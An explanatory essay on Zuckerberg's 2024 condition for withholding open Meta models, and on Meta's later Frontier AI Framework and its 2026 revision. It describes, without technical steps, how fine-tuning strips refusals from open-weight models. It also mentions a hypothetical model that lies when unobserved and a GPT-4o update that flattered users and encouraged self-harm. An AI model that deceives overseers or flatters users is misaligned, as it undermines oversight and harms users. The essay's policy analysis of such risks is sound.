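# Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 condition for not releasing Meta's AI models openly

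## What was Meta releasing in April 2024, and what does opening a model's weights involve?

On 18 April 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would not publish an AI model if the model changed in kind and publishing it no longer seemed responsible. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, then let almost anyone download its best language models; its main American rivals did not offer theirs this way. Meta has since published some models and withheld others. It might withhold a model because it fears what the model could do, because the model turned out badly, or because it thinks giving the model away is bad business. Zuckerberg's condition covers only the first reason.

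Zuckerberg made the remark to Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a long-form interview series. The episode, titled *Mark Zuckerberg*, came out on the day Meta released Llama 3, the third generation of its language models. Zuckerberg said Meta was training three versions, with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (8B, 70B and 405B). Meta released the two smaller ones that day. The 405B model was still in training, and he hoped to release it later in the year.

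### What a person gets with the weights

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. A language model uses them to calculate which fragment of a word is likely to follow a stretch of text. Anyone who has the weights and some fairly ordinary code can run the model.

Finding the weights accounts for nearly all the expense. According to Meta's documentation for Llama 3, training the two smaller models took 7.7 million hours of processor time on more than 15 trillion word fragments, a cost nobody else needs to bear once the models are public. Running a trained model costs much less. According to *Welcome Llama 3*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many such models, the 8B version needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming graphics card has, or about 7 gigabytes in compressed form. At the same two bytes per weight, 70B needs roughly 140 gigabytes and 405B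 roughly 810, far more than a home computer holds. As the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, the risk of misuse for the most capable open models therefore lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) count a model as open even if its developer keeps the training data and code private, sets an age limit for users or forbids certain uses. All other models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the developer's products or a paid interface. Kapoor and colleagues admit that this division is crude, since there are many ways to release a model partially. They keep it because many of the risks people describe arise when the developer gives up sole control of the weights.

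Anyone who has a model's weights can also change the model. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Meta published each Llama 3 model both in a raw form, which only continues text, and in a form it had fine-tuned to follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests. Others can fine-tune the models further, and Hugging Face's guide includes a recipe that takes about four hours on a single processor. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own records without sending them to another company. Somebody else can use the same method to remove the refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning on enough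 data can undo any model's safeguards, so technical defences can at best make the job laborious.

Researchers have also weakened the safeguards of closed models, using fine-tuning services that some developers sell, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5 by January 2024. But the developer decides what the service allows and can withdraw it. The developer can also run separate filters that check a closed model's inputs and outputs. Meta offered a filter of this kind, Llama Guard 2, alongside Llama 3 and recommended that developers use one, but a person running the model at home can leave it out.

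### Why a release is final

A company that runs a closed model can withdraw a version it has released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier one. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its own copy and published a better one, but the copies already on other people's machines would have kept working.

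The developer also cannot see, by default, what people do with those copies, because they run on users' own computers or on rented servers. Requests to a closed model pass through a service that the developer controls, so it can check who its customers are, look for signs of abuse and cut people off. Kapoor and colleagues allow that the developer of an open-weight model could arrange some monitoring with businesses that specialise in hosting models, since these businesses know which models they are running. That would catch careless users more readily than determined ones, who can run the model elsewhere.

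A contract adds little control over a model once its weights are released. Under Llama 3's licence, Meta can end the agreement with anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model. But Meta has no general way to detect the breach or check the deletion.

### From LLaMA to Llama 3

Meta had already faced this problem with LLaMA, the first model in the series. Meta announced it in *Introducing LLaMA*, dated 24 February 2023, and offered it in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, for noncommercial research only. Academics, public bodies and industrial laboratories could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the whole package. *Runaway LLaMA*, a contemporary account of the leak, describes how copies soon appeared on public sites, Meta filed takedown requests, and a programmer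 got the 13-billion-parameter version running on a laptop. A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley disagreed. In a U.S. Senate letter (2023), they told Zuckerberg that Meta should have expected the leak and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risks beforehand. They granted that open models help researchers find and fix flaws, and that closed development could entrench incumbent firms. Their sixth question was whether Meta had any policy on when a model should not be available to the public, for instance because it was highly capable at particular tasks. Patel asked Zuckerberg much the same question ten months later. Experts who spoke to VentureBeat saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI, as it came while Congress was considering how to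 regulate the technology.

Despite the senators' questions, Meta went on to release model weights more openly. On 18 July 2023 Meta (2023) published the weights of Llama 2 free of charge for both research and commercial use, and argued that openness was safer because many outside developers could test the models and find problems quickly. According to a footnote in the research paper, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta was delaying the 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to "red team" it sufficiently, which means deliberately attacking it to look for dangerous behaviour. So Meta had withheld a model on safety grounds before Zuckerberg stated his condition, although the reason was unfinished testing and the footnote does not mention any dangerous ability.

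Llama 3 followed nine months later. Meta (2024) announced the 8B and 70B models as the first of a larger collection and published early test results for the collection's biggest model, which it said had over 400 billion parameters.

### The licence, and the quarrel over "open source"

Meta calls these models open source, and Zuckerberg used the term throughout the interview. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejects the label. Its definition forbids a licence from discriminating against any person, group or field of activity. *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the organisation's response to Llama 2, finds that Meta's licence breaks this rule by limiting commercial use by some companies and ruling out whole areas of work, such as controlled drugs and critical infrastructure, where a model might do a great deal of good. The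 organisation repeated the charge against the Llama 3 series in a later statement, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. A separate complaint concerns the training data, which the European Open Source AI Index lists as undisclosed for Llama 3. Meta's own documentation describes the terms as a "custom commercial license". "Open-weight" is the more exact name, since it means only that people can download the weights.

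A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before a Llama version came out must ask Meta for a licence to use that version, and Meta may refuse. The threshold applies only at release, so a company that passes it later keeps its rights to that version.

Zuckerberg told Patel that the limit was meant to make the large cloud companies negotiate with Meta. If Microsoft or Amazon wanted to resell Llama to their customers, Meta wanted a share of the revenue. He said Meta had made deals with essentially all the major cloud providers for Llama 2, but he did not expect this to become its main business.

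Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, read the clause differently when it first appeared. She noted that the threshold also seemed to catch Snapchat, with 750 million users, and TikTok, which compete with Meta for attention and aren't known for selling cloud computing. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told her that the clause looked like a way to keep large competitors from benefiting. The wording favours this broader reading, because the clause applies to any company above the threshold, whatever that company wants the model for. A social network that only wanted to build a chatbot for its own users would need Meta's permission too. Zuckerberg's reason explains why the clause covers cloud companies, but not why it covers other large companies.

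Another term protected Meta more directly by barring people from using Llama 3 or its output to improve any other large language model. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that Meta dropped this ban three months later with Llama 3.1. The 700-million-user limit was still in Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* in 2025.

### Why Meta's choice mattered

With Llama 3, Meta was trying to match abilities that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had so far offered only in closed, paid services, Fortune (2024) reported on the day. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, the raw 8B model nearly matched the largest Llama 2, which was almost nine times its size, scoring 66.6 per cent against 69.7. Zuckerberg said the unfinished 405B model was scoring around 85. The Decoder's *Why Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg is willing to give away*, a summary of the interview,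 judged that the 405B model could compete on such tests with GPT-4 and Claude 3, the best closed models of the time.

For people worried about misuse, this meant that a model nearly as capable as the best available would soon be released, that nobody could recall it, and that anybody with the hardware could strip its safeguards. It was much less clear how much harm would follow. The useful measure is marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models, web searches and other tools. Two months before the interview, Kapoor and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, reviewed seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. They found that past studies had mostly failed to establish the marginal risk of open models, though this lack of evidence does not show that the risk was small. They also expected the answer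 to change as models improved. They weighed the risk against the benefits of open models, which researchers can inspect and competitors can build on, and which stop a handful of firms from deciding alone how AI may behave.

Governments had not settled the question either. The European Union's AI Act partly exempted open models. In the United States, a presidential order had told the Department of Commerce to report on their risks and benefits. Meta argued in a submission to the agency handling the matter that developers should decide for themselves how openly to release each model. Developers already did this in practice, so the decision on the 405B model was Meta's, and the company could not reverse it after publishing the weights.

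## What exactly did Zuckerberg say in the interview?

The interview lasts about 78 minutes and is available as video, audio and a human-edited transcript on Patel's website. Marquette University keeps a copy of the video in its Zuckerberg Files, an archive of his public statements. The video is listed there under Zuckerberg and Patel (2024), as *Interview with Dwarkesh Patel on Llama 3, $10B Models, Caesar Augustus*. The transcript's timestamps run about 40 seconds earlier than YouTube's for the same passages.

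The edited version of the interview leaves out many uses of "like" and "you know". A machine transcript of Patel's audio shows other changes. Zuckerberg said that opening a model might be "just not responsible", and the edited version drops the "just". He worried about "some actor who you don't trust", which became an "untrustworthy actor". Neither change affects what he meant. Still, these are spoken answers, some of them improvised, so their exact wording matters less than it would in a contract.

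### The safety condition

Zuckerberg brought up withholding models unprompted. Patel had asked whether the arrival of AI was as significant as the evolution of human beings. Zuckerberg replied that intelligence was turning out to be separable from consciousness and agency, which made AI a very valuable tool. At 37:21, he added that it was hard to predict where the technology would go, so nobody should be dogmatic about how to develop it.

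Zuckerberg said Meta was very much in favour of open source, "but I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He was inclined to think that opening models was good for other developers and for Meta, which would benefit from what they invented. But if at some point there was "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of", he said, "and we feel like it's not responsible to open source it, then we won't".

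A qualitative change is a change in kind, which might include an ability that no earlier model had but presumably not a few more points on an exam. Zuckerberg did not define the term, and he used it loosely elsewhere. Half an hour later, while discussing better products rather than danger, he called the new uses that developers might find for a model "qualitatively different things".

The idea of a change in kind is also hard to reconcile with his view of how AI develops. At 13:20, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most of the mental work people can do, was not "one thing". He expected developers to add one ability after another and did not believe in a single threshold. At 33:43, he said that physical constraints made an overnight leap to extreme intelligence unlikely. If he is right, each model may look only a little different from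 the one before, and Meta may never face a release at which the change is obvious. A particular ability could still improve gradually until it became dangerous, and he did not say how Meta would recognise that point.

The condition applies only if a model has a striking new ability and Meta also judges that opening the model would be irresponsible. Zuckerberg did not promise to open every model that fell short of the condition, and he had just said that he had made no such commitment. The wording also leaves out some safety decisions, such as Meta's delay of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2.

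The "we" in "we feel" is Meta. Zuckerberg named no regulator, outside panel or test to decide this, and since he controls the votes on Meta's shares, the final judgement would be his. "Feel" also sets no standard of evidence. An outsider could show that a model had a dangerous new ability, but could not show that Meta's leaders thought it irresponsible to publish the weights unless those leaders said so.

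Zuckerberg's firmest words in the sentence are "Then we won't," but they apply only to releasing a model openly. Meta could decide that a model was too dangerous to give away and still run it inside WhatsApp, where the company could watch what people did with it.

He was also talking about particular models. Just before stating the condition, he said "you want to look at it with each release". Patel took "the thing" to mean a model, though it could also mean AI in general, and asked next about Llama 4 and Llama 5. Zuckerberg answered in the same terms. So if Meta withheld one model under this condition, it could still open a smaller one the same day or a safer one the next year. Zuckerberg announced no date or level of ability at which open releases would end, but they could end anyway if every new model had the troubling ability and Meta reached the same judgement each time.

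### Which change would count?

At 38:07, Patel asked what Meta might see while training Llama 4 or Llama 5 that would make Zuckerberg unsure about releasing the model openly.

Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract. He said that any product can behave badly, and that this is acceptable as long as its maker can reduce the harm. For instance, Meta had spent a lot of time working to stop Llama 2 from helping people commit violence. He therefore preferred to ask "what things would we not be able to mitigate after it shows that".

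He declined to list any such things because there were too many ways for a model to be good or bad. He compared this with social media, where Meta had identified 18 or 19 categories of harmful behaviour and built AI systems to detect them. He expected people would eventually sort the harms of language models into similar categories, and said Meta was researching this.

Zuckerberg's answer makes release depend on what Meta can do about a model's abilities, rather than on the abilities themselves. That is reasonable up to a point, since many useful abilities are dangerous in some hands. But the comparison with social media is flawed. Meta runs its detection systems on its own servers, so a user who posts a threat on Facebook can't switch them off. Meta has no such control over an open model that people run on their own computers.

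Patel raised this at 41:04. He said other people can remove a mitigation based on fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is often a superficial layer over abilities the model still has. He thought the models of the day were far from dangerous and more like a Google search. But he asked how Meta would mitigate the risk from a model that could, like a biologist in a chat, look at a Petri dish and explain why someone's smallpox sample had failed to grow.

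"That's true," Zuckerberg said at 41:44. He thought most people would use a model as it came, but some acting in bad faith would "try to strip out all the bad stuff", by which he evidently meant the protections against it. He agreed that this was an issue. He then said that AI concentrated in one institution might be as dangerous as AI available to everyone, and that people discussed this danger less.

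Zuckerberg based his argument on computer security. Software is full of undiscovered holes, so someone who could travel back a year or two, knowing which holes had since been found, could break into almost any system. A very capable AI might find such holes by itself and give its owner the same advantage. Open-source software has been part of society's defence against such attacks, because many people examine the code, and when someone finds a fault, banks, hospitals and governments can all install the repair. Zuckerberg thought that widely available AI would harden the world's systems in a similar way and keep the various AIs in check. He worried most about an untrustworthy government or company having an AI far stronger than everyone else's.

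This argument is about how AI is distributed overall, and it could be right even if releasing a particular model openly would be a mistake. But it offers no way to mitigate the harm in the smallpox case. Zuckerberg's own test was whether Meta could mitigate a harm, and he had now agreed that people could strip out its main mitigation. Taken strictly, the test means Meta should withhold any model whose seriously harmful abilities are held back only by its training to refuse. Zuckerberg did not draw this conclusion. He seems to have relied instead on bad-faith users being few, other people's AI countering them, and the abilities in question not yet being serious.

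### Bioweapons and deception

Patel said he would prefer the balanced world Zuckerberg described, if it worked. At 45:49 he asked how it would work, and whether everyone else would use their AI to develop vaccines very fast if somebody used AI to make a biological weapon.

Zuckerberg returned to the example of hacking, saying that an attacker with a weaker AI would succeed less often against a system protected by a stronger one. Patel asked how he knew the rest of the world was like that, and whether bioweapons might be an exception. "I don't know that everything in the world is like that," Zuckerberg said at 46:32. He thought it made a lot of sense to worry about bioweapons in particular, and said Meta could try not to train certain knowledge into a model. But he said a sufficiently bad actor could still be a risk if nobody else had AI that could understand and balance the threat, which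 was something "we need to watch out for".

This exchange comes closest to an example of what might meet the condition, though Zuckerberg never called it one. His suggested mitigation is stronger than training a model to refuse, because removing a refusal exposes knowledge the model already has, while missing knowledge has to be found and added back. Patel had already pointed out that people can add it by fine-tuning. The difficulty would depend on the knowledge and on who was trying. The appeal to balance is weaker for biology than for software. A software fix can reach millions of computers within days, but a vaccine has to be developed, made and injected into people, some of whom will already be ill.

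At 47:19 Patel raised another kind of danger. He asked Zuckerberg to suppose that Meta was training Llama 4 and the model lied because it thought nobody was watching. Patel did not expect this of Llama 4, but he asked whether something like it would make Zuckerberg worry about having billions of copies in the world.

Zuckerberg said Meta mostly saw hallucination, which is when a model states something false without any sign that it is trying to mislead. He wondered how one would tell that apart from deception. The deception that worried him most was people generating misinformation and spreading it through Meta's networks. He said that some abuse, such as hate speech, hardly adapts to defences. People are not getting better at being racist, so detection systems can overtake them. Governments that interfere in elections do adapt, and they return with a new technique whenever Meta blocks the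 old one. He thought Meta was at least winning this arms race for now.

Zuckerberg had moved away from the question about a lying model, but in the same answer he gave his clearest account of how Meta would decide. Whether the model was Llama 4 or Llama 6, Meta would look at how it behaved and what the company could mitigate, and "then we'll make our assessment on whether we can make it open source". Meta would also consider what outside researchers were seeing, which was part of the reason for opening models. But unless Meta gives outsiders early access, they can study only the models it has already released, so their findings can inform only later decisions.

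"For the foreseeable future I'm optimistic we will be able to," he added, without giving a number of years. A few minutes later, at 52:28, Patel asked him to confirm that Meta's future models with hundreds of billions of parameters would be open too. Zuckerberg said yes, "subject to all the questions that we just talked about". He also repeated that he did not think a runaway increase in machine intelligence was particularly likely. Patel said that keeping one's options open seemed reasonable, given how much nobody knew. He mentioned that China might use an open American design to catch up and then win an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Zuckerberg said "Yeah", and they moved on to the metaverse.

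### The commercial condition

At 1:01:15, Zuckerberg said that contemporaries of the Roman emperor Augustus understood peace only as a short rest before the next attack. He thought investors made a similar mistake about Meta's open source releases. They could not see why Meta would give its models away, and assumed the models would be open only temporarily before Meta made them proprietary.

At 1:04:53, Patel asked Zuckerberg whether Meta would openly release a model that cost $10 billion if it were totally safe and the people who tested it had also been able to fine-tune it.

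Zuckerberg replied, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." Patel asked whether it would help, after $10 billion of research. Zuckerberg said Meta would have to evaluate this as time went on.

The Decoder reported that Zuckerberg was willing to open such a model if it passed safety tests and benefited everyone involved, which is more generous to him than his actual answer. Patel had stipulated that the model was safe so that they could discuss the money, and Zuckerberg named only Meta as a beneficiary in his reply.

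Zuckerberg explained how giving away a model could benefit Meta financially. Meta generally keeps the code for products such as Instagram private but opens the infrastructure beneath them. His main example was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta published its designs for servers, network switches and data centres. Other companies adopted the designs, suppliers organised themselves around them, and larger volumes brought prices down, which he said had saved Meta billions of dollars. The company expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, perhaps a hundred billion or more. If outsiders found a way to run its models 10 per cent more efficiently, Meta would save ten billion dollars on a hundred billion dollars of such spending. And if rivals had comparable models, Meta would not be giving away much of an advantage.

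Zuckerberg also gave independence as a reason for openness. Apple and Google control what developers can offer on mobile phones, and he complained that Apple took a share of Meta's money and, worse, had blocked features that Meta wanted to launch. He did not want a few companies with closed AI models to gain the same power. Meta could avoid depending on them by building its own model without publishing the weights, but Zuckerberg argued that other developers did not want gatekeepers either, so they would adopt an open model, improve it and make Meta's products better. He said Meta's apps would still be different enough from everyone else's that sharing the underlying model would not matter.

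Then he described a case in which this reasoning might fail. "Maybe the model ends up being more of the product itself," he said. Deciding whether to open it would then be "a trickier economic calculation", because Meta would be commoditising itself, or turning its own product into something people could get cheaply anywhere. But from what he could see, "it doesn't seem like we're in that zone".

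By Zuckerberg's own account, then, the investors he had just gently mocked might turn out to be right if Meta's business changed. Meta could withhold the weights of a safe model for commercial reasons, or of one that would be profitable to release for safety reasons. An outsider who knew only that Meta had closed a model could not tell which condition had failed.

Zuckerberg did not say how he would weigh safety against Meta's interest. He had mentioned Meta's interest alongside the safety condition, and the benefits he described there were all reasons to release. The interview did not cover the harder case of a model that is somewhat worrying but very useful to Meta as an open release, because Patel's hypothetical set safety aside.

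### The request for a written rule

At 1:10:55, Patel said he wished Meta had some sort of framework. Other labs, he said, had written down in advance that if they saw a certain concrete thing, they would not open a model, or might not deploy it at all. With a written rule, the company would be prepared and everyone else would know what to expect.

Zuckerberg called this "a fair point on the existential risk side", meaning risks that threaten humanity as a whole. But he said Meta was concentrating on harms it could already see, such as models that helped people commit violence or fraud. Existential risk was perhaps more interesting intellectually, he said, but the everyday harms needed more of the effort, and he did not want to give them too little attention. Patel replied that Meta was big enough to handle both, then changed the subject. Zuckerberg never said whether Meta would write such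 a rule, though the company later published written frameworks.

The edited transcript omits the words "we have lines on", which Zuckerberg says in Patel's audio before he describes the violence and fraud that Meta does not want its models to assist. The omission matters a little because he was apparently saying that Meta already had limits for everyday harms but lacked them for the extreme risks Patel was asking about. A rule written in advance would be most useful for those extreme risks, because a company that waits to see the harm first may already have published the weights.

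He also guessed that everyday harms would be the ones that mattered for the current models, the next generation and "maybe even the generation after that". Counting from Llama 3, that runs through Llama 4 and possibly Llama 5. He did not expect a qualitative change soon, which helps explain why he was in no hurry to say what would count as one.

### Was the hedge new?

In January 2024, three months before the interview, Zuckerberg announced in a video that Meta was trying to build general intelligence. According to VentureBeat, he wrote in the caption that Meta's long-term vision was to build it, "open source it responsibly" and make it widely available. Engadget's article *Mark Zuckerberg is the latest billionaire who wants to create artificial general* reported much the same phrase from the version on Threads, Meta's social network.

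In a press interview at about the same time, Zuckerberg was more careful than in this statement, which a viewer could easily have taken as a promise to give AGI away, without reading "responsibly" as a condition. He said that Meta would generally lean towards open source as long as that made sense and was safe and responsible, and that he did not want an earlier promise to lock him in. This already outlined both of his later conditions, since "made sense" leaves room for business reasons. In April he added that a change in capability might lead Meta not to release a model openly.

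Zuckerberg had taken a similar position in June 2023, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the balance of considerations strongly favoured openness at that stage. Analytics India Magazine reported his view that a company which thought it was close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, ought to discuss openness and think it through a lot more. He told Fridman that Meta had not decided what it would do in that position and was probably a long way from it.

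He took the same position in front of politicians that September, at a closed forum organised by Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer. His prepared text, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (Zuckerberg, 2023), described Meta as "not zealots about this" and said it did not open everything. If AI systems ever got close to superintelligence, the text continued, "these equities will shift and we'll reconsider this approach". The equities were competing interests, including American leadership, security and wider access to the technology.

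Zuckerberg had voiced this reservation at least ten months before the Patel interview, but on different terms. In 2023 he said only that Meta would reconsider releasing its models openly if it had superintelligence, which is a very high bar. In April 2024 he said Meta would not open a model if a qualitative change made release seem irresponsible. A model could meet that condition while remaining far less capable than people at most things. The later version could therefore apply sooner and commits Meta to more once it does, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

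Fortune (2025) later cited the podcast remark as evidence that Zuckerberg had left himself "some wiggle room" on open source. That description is fair, and Zuckerberg was open about it. Before giving any reason for holding something back, he told Patel that he was not committed to releasing everything.

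## What would count as meeting the condition?

Zuckerberg never said what kind of change would make Meta withhold a model, and people can read his condition in at least three ways.

On an absolute reading, a model meets the condition when it reaches a fixed level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent, whatever other models can do. On a marginal reading, whether a model meets the condition depends on how much its release adds to the risk people already face from existing models and information. On a mitigation reading, a model meets the condition if it could do serious harm that Meta could not prevent once the weights were public.

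Zuckerberg's words fit the mitigation reading best, because when Patel pressed him for an example, Zuckerberg asked what Meta would be unable to mitigate. The phrase "qualitative change" is closer to the absolute reading, since it describes the model and not its competitors. He did not mention marginal risk, although his argument that widely available AI would keep bad actors in check depends on what AI everyone else has. Meta still based its first written rules largely on marginal risk.

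### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that small groups with some scientific training are trying to make a known biological weapon. All the numbers are invented. The groups succeed 10 per cent of the time with books, the web and ordinary software, 30 per cent with the best open-weight models already available, and 32 per cent with Meta's new model. Meta has trained the new model to refuse to help, but a group can undo this with a few days of fine-tuning.

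If Meta had set an absolute threshold of 25 per cent, it would have to withhold the model. On the marginal reading, it would probably publish, because the release raises the success rate by only two percentage points. On the mitigation reading, the answer depends on how much of the harm Meta is responsible for. Meta cannot stop a retrained copy from helping a group, so the model meets the condition if all of that help counts. If only help that the group could not get elsewhere counts, the harm Meta cannot mitigate is again a rise of two percentage points in the success rate.

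The case for counting only the difference is that Meta's decision affects nothing else. If Meta withholds the model, the groups download an older one and succeed 30 per cent of the time anyway, while hospitals and small companies go without a better model. An absolute line could also permanently stop Meta from publishing once every competent model had crossed it, without making anyone much safer. This is why Kapoor and colleagues wanted people to judge open models by their marginal risk.

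Still, an increase of two percentage points may be a lot. Over a thousand attempts, it would mean 320 successes instead of 300, and twenty more successful biological attacks would be a catastrophe. A limit on marginal risk has to account for how bad each success would be, as well as how much more likely it becomes.

Small increases also add up. If developers publish ten models in a row and each adds two percentage points, the success rate climbs from 30 to 50 per cent, though no single release looks important. Each model, including Meta's own, becomes part of the baseline for the next.

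The difference is hard to measure, too. Researchers would need about 8,400 attempts with each model to have an 80 per cent chance of telling 32 per cent from 30 at the usual standard of statistical significance. They would need only about 50 attempts with AI and 50 without to tell 32 per cent from the 10 per cent that groups manage without AI. A developer that compares its model only with the previous one will therefore often miss a real difference.

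Whether a model meets the condition also depends on what counts as already available. A rival's closed model may contain as much information about biology as Meta's, but the rival still controls access to it. If Meta treated that model as something attackers already had, it would underestimate what an open release adds.

### The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

Patel had asked for a rule written in advance. A month after the interview, Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which several AI companies made at a summit in Seoul. On 3 February 2025, it published its *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025). The framework covers only catastrophic risks that a model might create directly.

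Meta started from the outcomes it wanted to prevent, on the grounds that these change more slowly than what models can do. It included an outcome only if it passed four tests:

- Plausible: experts can trace a path to the outcome and simulate part of that path.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be devastating, large in scale and possibly irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can yet bring the outcome about with existing tools at that scale, at that cost or with that type of attacker.
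- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the effects at once, or would have no feasible way to put them right.

Meta listed six such outcomes. Three concern computers: a fully automated break-in at a large, well-defended company; automated discovery and use of serious unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can repair them; and fraud that does widespread economic damage. The other three concern weapons. People with low or moderate skill might become able to make known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact. Highly skilled groups might make biological weapons that match the most harmful known agents, or develop new ones with abilities no known agent has.

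For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios, each describing an essential part of the path to it. In one, small groups with limited skill reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures, which is close to Patel's example of an AI that helps someone grow smallpox. Meta thought the abilities a model would need for this included interpreting scientific images and data.

Meta then tests an early version of a model for the relevant abilities. If the model lacks them, training continues. If it has them, Meta tests further, sometimes with an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only existing resources. Meta then puts the model at one of three levels.

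A model is at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the setting where it plans to use the model. Meta must then pause development and limit access to a few experts. It looks for mitigations and for any further barrier between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds such a barrier, it writes a new scenario around that barrier and rates the model again, possibly at a lower level.

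A model is at the high level if it gives "significant uplift" towards a scenario without enabling it. Only a core research team may use it, and Meta must not release it unless mitigations bring the risk down to moderate. A model at the moderate level gives no significant uplift, and Meta may release it.

The high level is stricter than Zuckerberg's condition, which ruled out only open release. Under the framework, a high-risk model could not leave the research team.

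Meta did not put a number on "significant". It explained in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not yet good enough to measure uplift definitively, so senior managers would make the final assessment with advice from experts.

Meta also set no separate threshold for open weights, and said it intended to keep releasing models openly. But it promised to take into account how it planned to release each model when judging its risk, including tools that attackers might add. The same model could therefore be rated moderate risk as a chatbot with filters and high risk as a download. This is a sensible way to apply Zuckerberg's condition, but most of the mitigations Meta listed, such as misuse filters and restrictions by country, suit closed models better.

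### Could a rival's release move the threshold?

Meta defined a model as uniquely enabling if the threat scenario would not occur without it. Suppose Meta builds the first model that lets an unskilled group make a chemical weapon, finds no way to mitigate the risk and stops work. Three months later, another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The scenario could now occur without Meta's model, so Meta's model no longer uniquely enables it and falls below the critical level, even though it is as dangerous as before.

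The model's risk rating may drop straight to moderate. In Meta's uplift studies, the people without the new model can use "existing AI models" as well as textbooks and the internet, and Meta did not limit those models to rivals' open-weight ones. If they have the rival's model, they will do about as well as people who have Meta's, and Meta will find no significant uplift. The new model in the invented example would probably pass this way too, since it adds only two points.

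The rival's release could even lead Meta to remove the outcome from its list. People could then bring it about with existing tools, so it would no longer be net new, and Meta had said it might remove outcomes that stopped passing its tests. Meta also defined frontier AI inconsistently. The introduction applied the framework to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but the glossary included only models that exceed them. Under the glossary's definition, the framework would not cover a model that only matched a dangerous rival.

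Meta's argument for the "uniquely" test works only while no rival has a model that enables the same step towards a catastrophe. Meta reasoned that if a model does not uniquely enable an essential step, that step is still a barrier, so nobody can use the model to cause the catastrophe. But the model may not be unique because other models enable the step too, in which case the barrier is gone and Meta's model is as useful to an attacker as the others.

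A moving threshold has some logic, because Meta adds little danger by publishing its own weights if the rival's really are public. But outsiders could not tell from the framework which abilities Meta would refuse to release, since that depended partly on what its least cautious competitor did. If two companies both had such a model ready and each expected the other to publish, neither would consider its own model unique, and each could use the other to justify publishing.

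### What Meta changed in April 2026

In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, commended Meta for keeping its promise to publish but found the meaning of "uniquely" unclear. The center also objected that Meta had considered only misuse by people, and not how AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, might cause a catastrophe themselves. Experts expected such agents to be a major trend in 2025.

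METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the safety frameworks of several companies, including Meta, and noted that there was no consensus on how much risk is acceptable. This is a difficulty for all three readings of Zuckerberg's condition, because each requires somebody to decide how much danger is too much.

Meta had answered part of this in advance, arguing in the 2025 framework that judging a model by its abilities alone would exaggerate the risk and hold back useful models. In April 2026 it changed its rules on both points the center had raised, though it did not present the changes as a reply.

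Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on 8 April, introduced the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* as an update of the *Frontier AI Framework*. The new framework is version 2 of the old one under a new name, and its change log begins with the February 2025 text. The log lists what Meta changed but not why. Meta applied version 2 to Muse Spark, the closed model it released in April.

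The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. A model can be a material factor without being the only one, so a rival's release does not automatically lower its rating. Meta also changed the baseline for the net-new test to what people could do with existing tools but without general-purpose AI, so an outcome no longer fails the test because a rival's chatbot already makes it possible.

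In the invented example, Meta would now compare 32 per cent with the 10 per cent that groups achieve without AI, so the model would add 22 percentage points instead of two. Meta would find it hard to call that immaterial. Meta also widened its definition of frontier AI to include models that are likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than its own earlier models, and any model whose training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.

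Rivals' models can still affect the result. One of the two tests for the critical level still includes the phrase "uniquely enable", and Meta still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing AI models. Someone inside Meta could also argue that a model is not a material factor if the attacker would have used another one instead. Because Meta has not ruled this argument out, the threshold can still move, though it is more stable than it was.

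Meta relabelled the high risk level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with mitigations", but the rules changed less than the labels. Meta could already release a high-risk model in 2025 once it had reduced the risk to moderate, and it must still reduce the risk that far and check that the mitigations work. At the critical level, it may continue development only after it has finished its risk assessments and put tested safeguards in place. Meta most clearly loosened its rules on who may use a dangerous model inside the company, replacing the limit to a few experts or a core research team with "heightened access controls".

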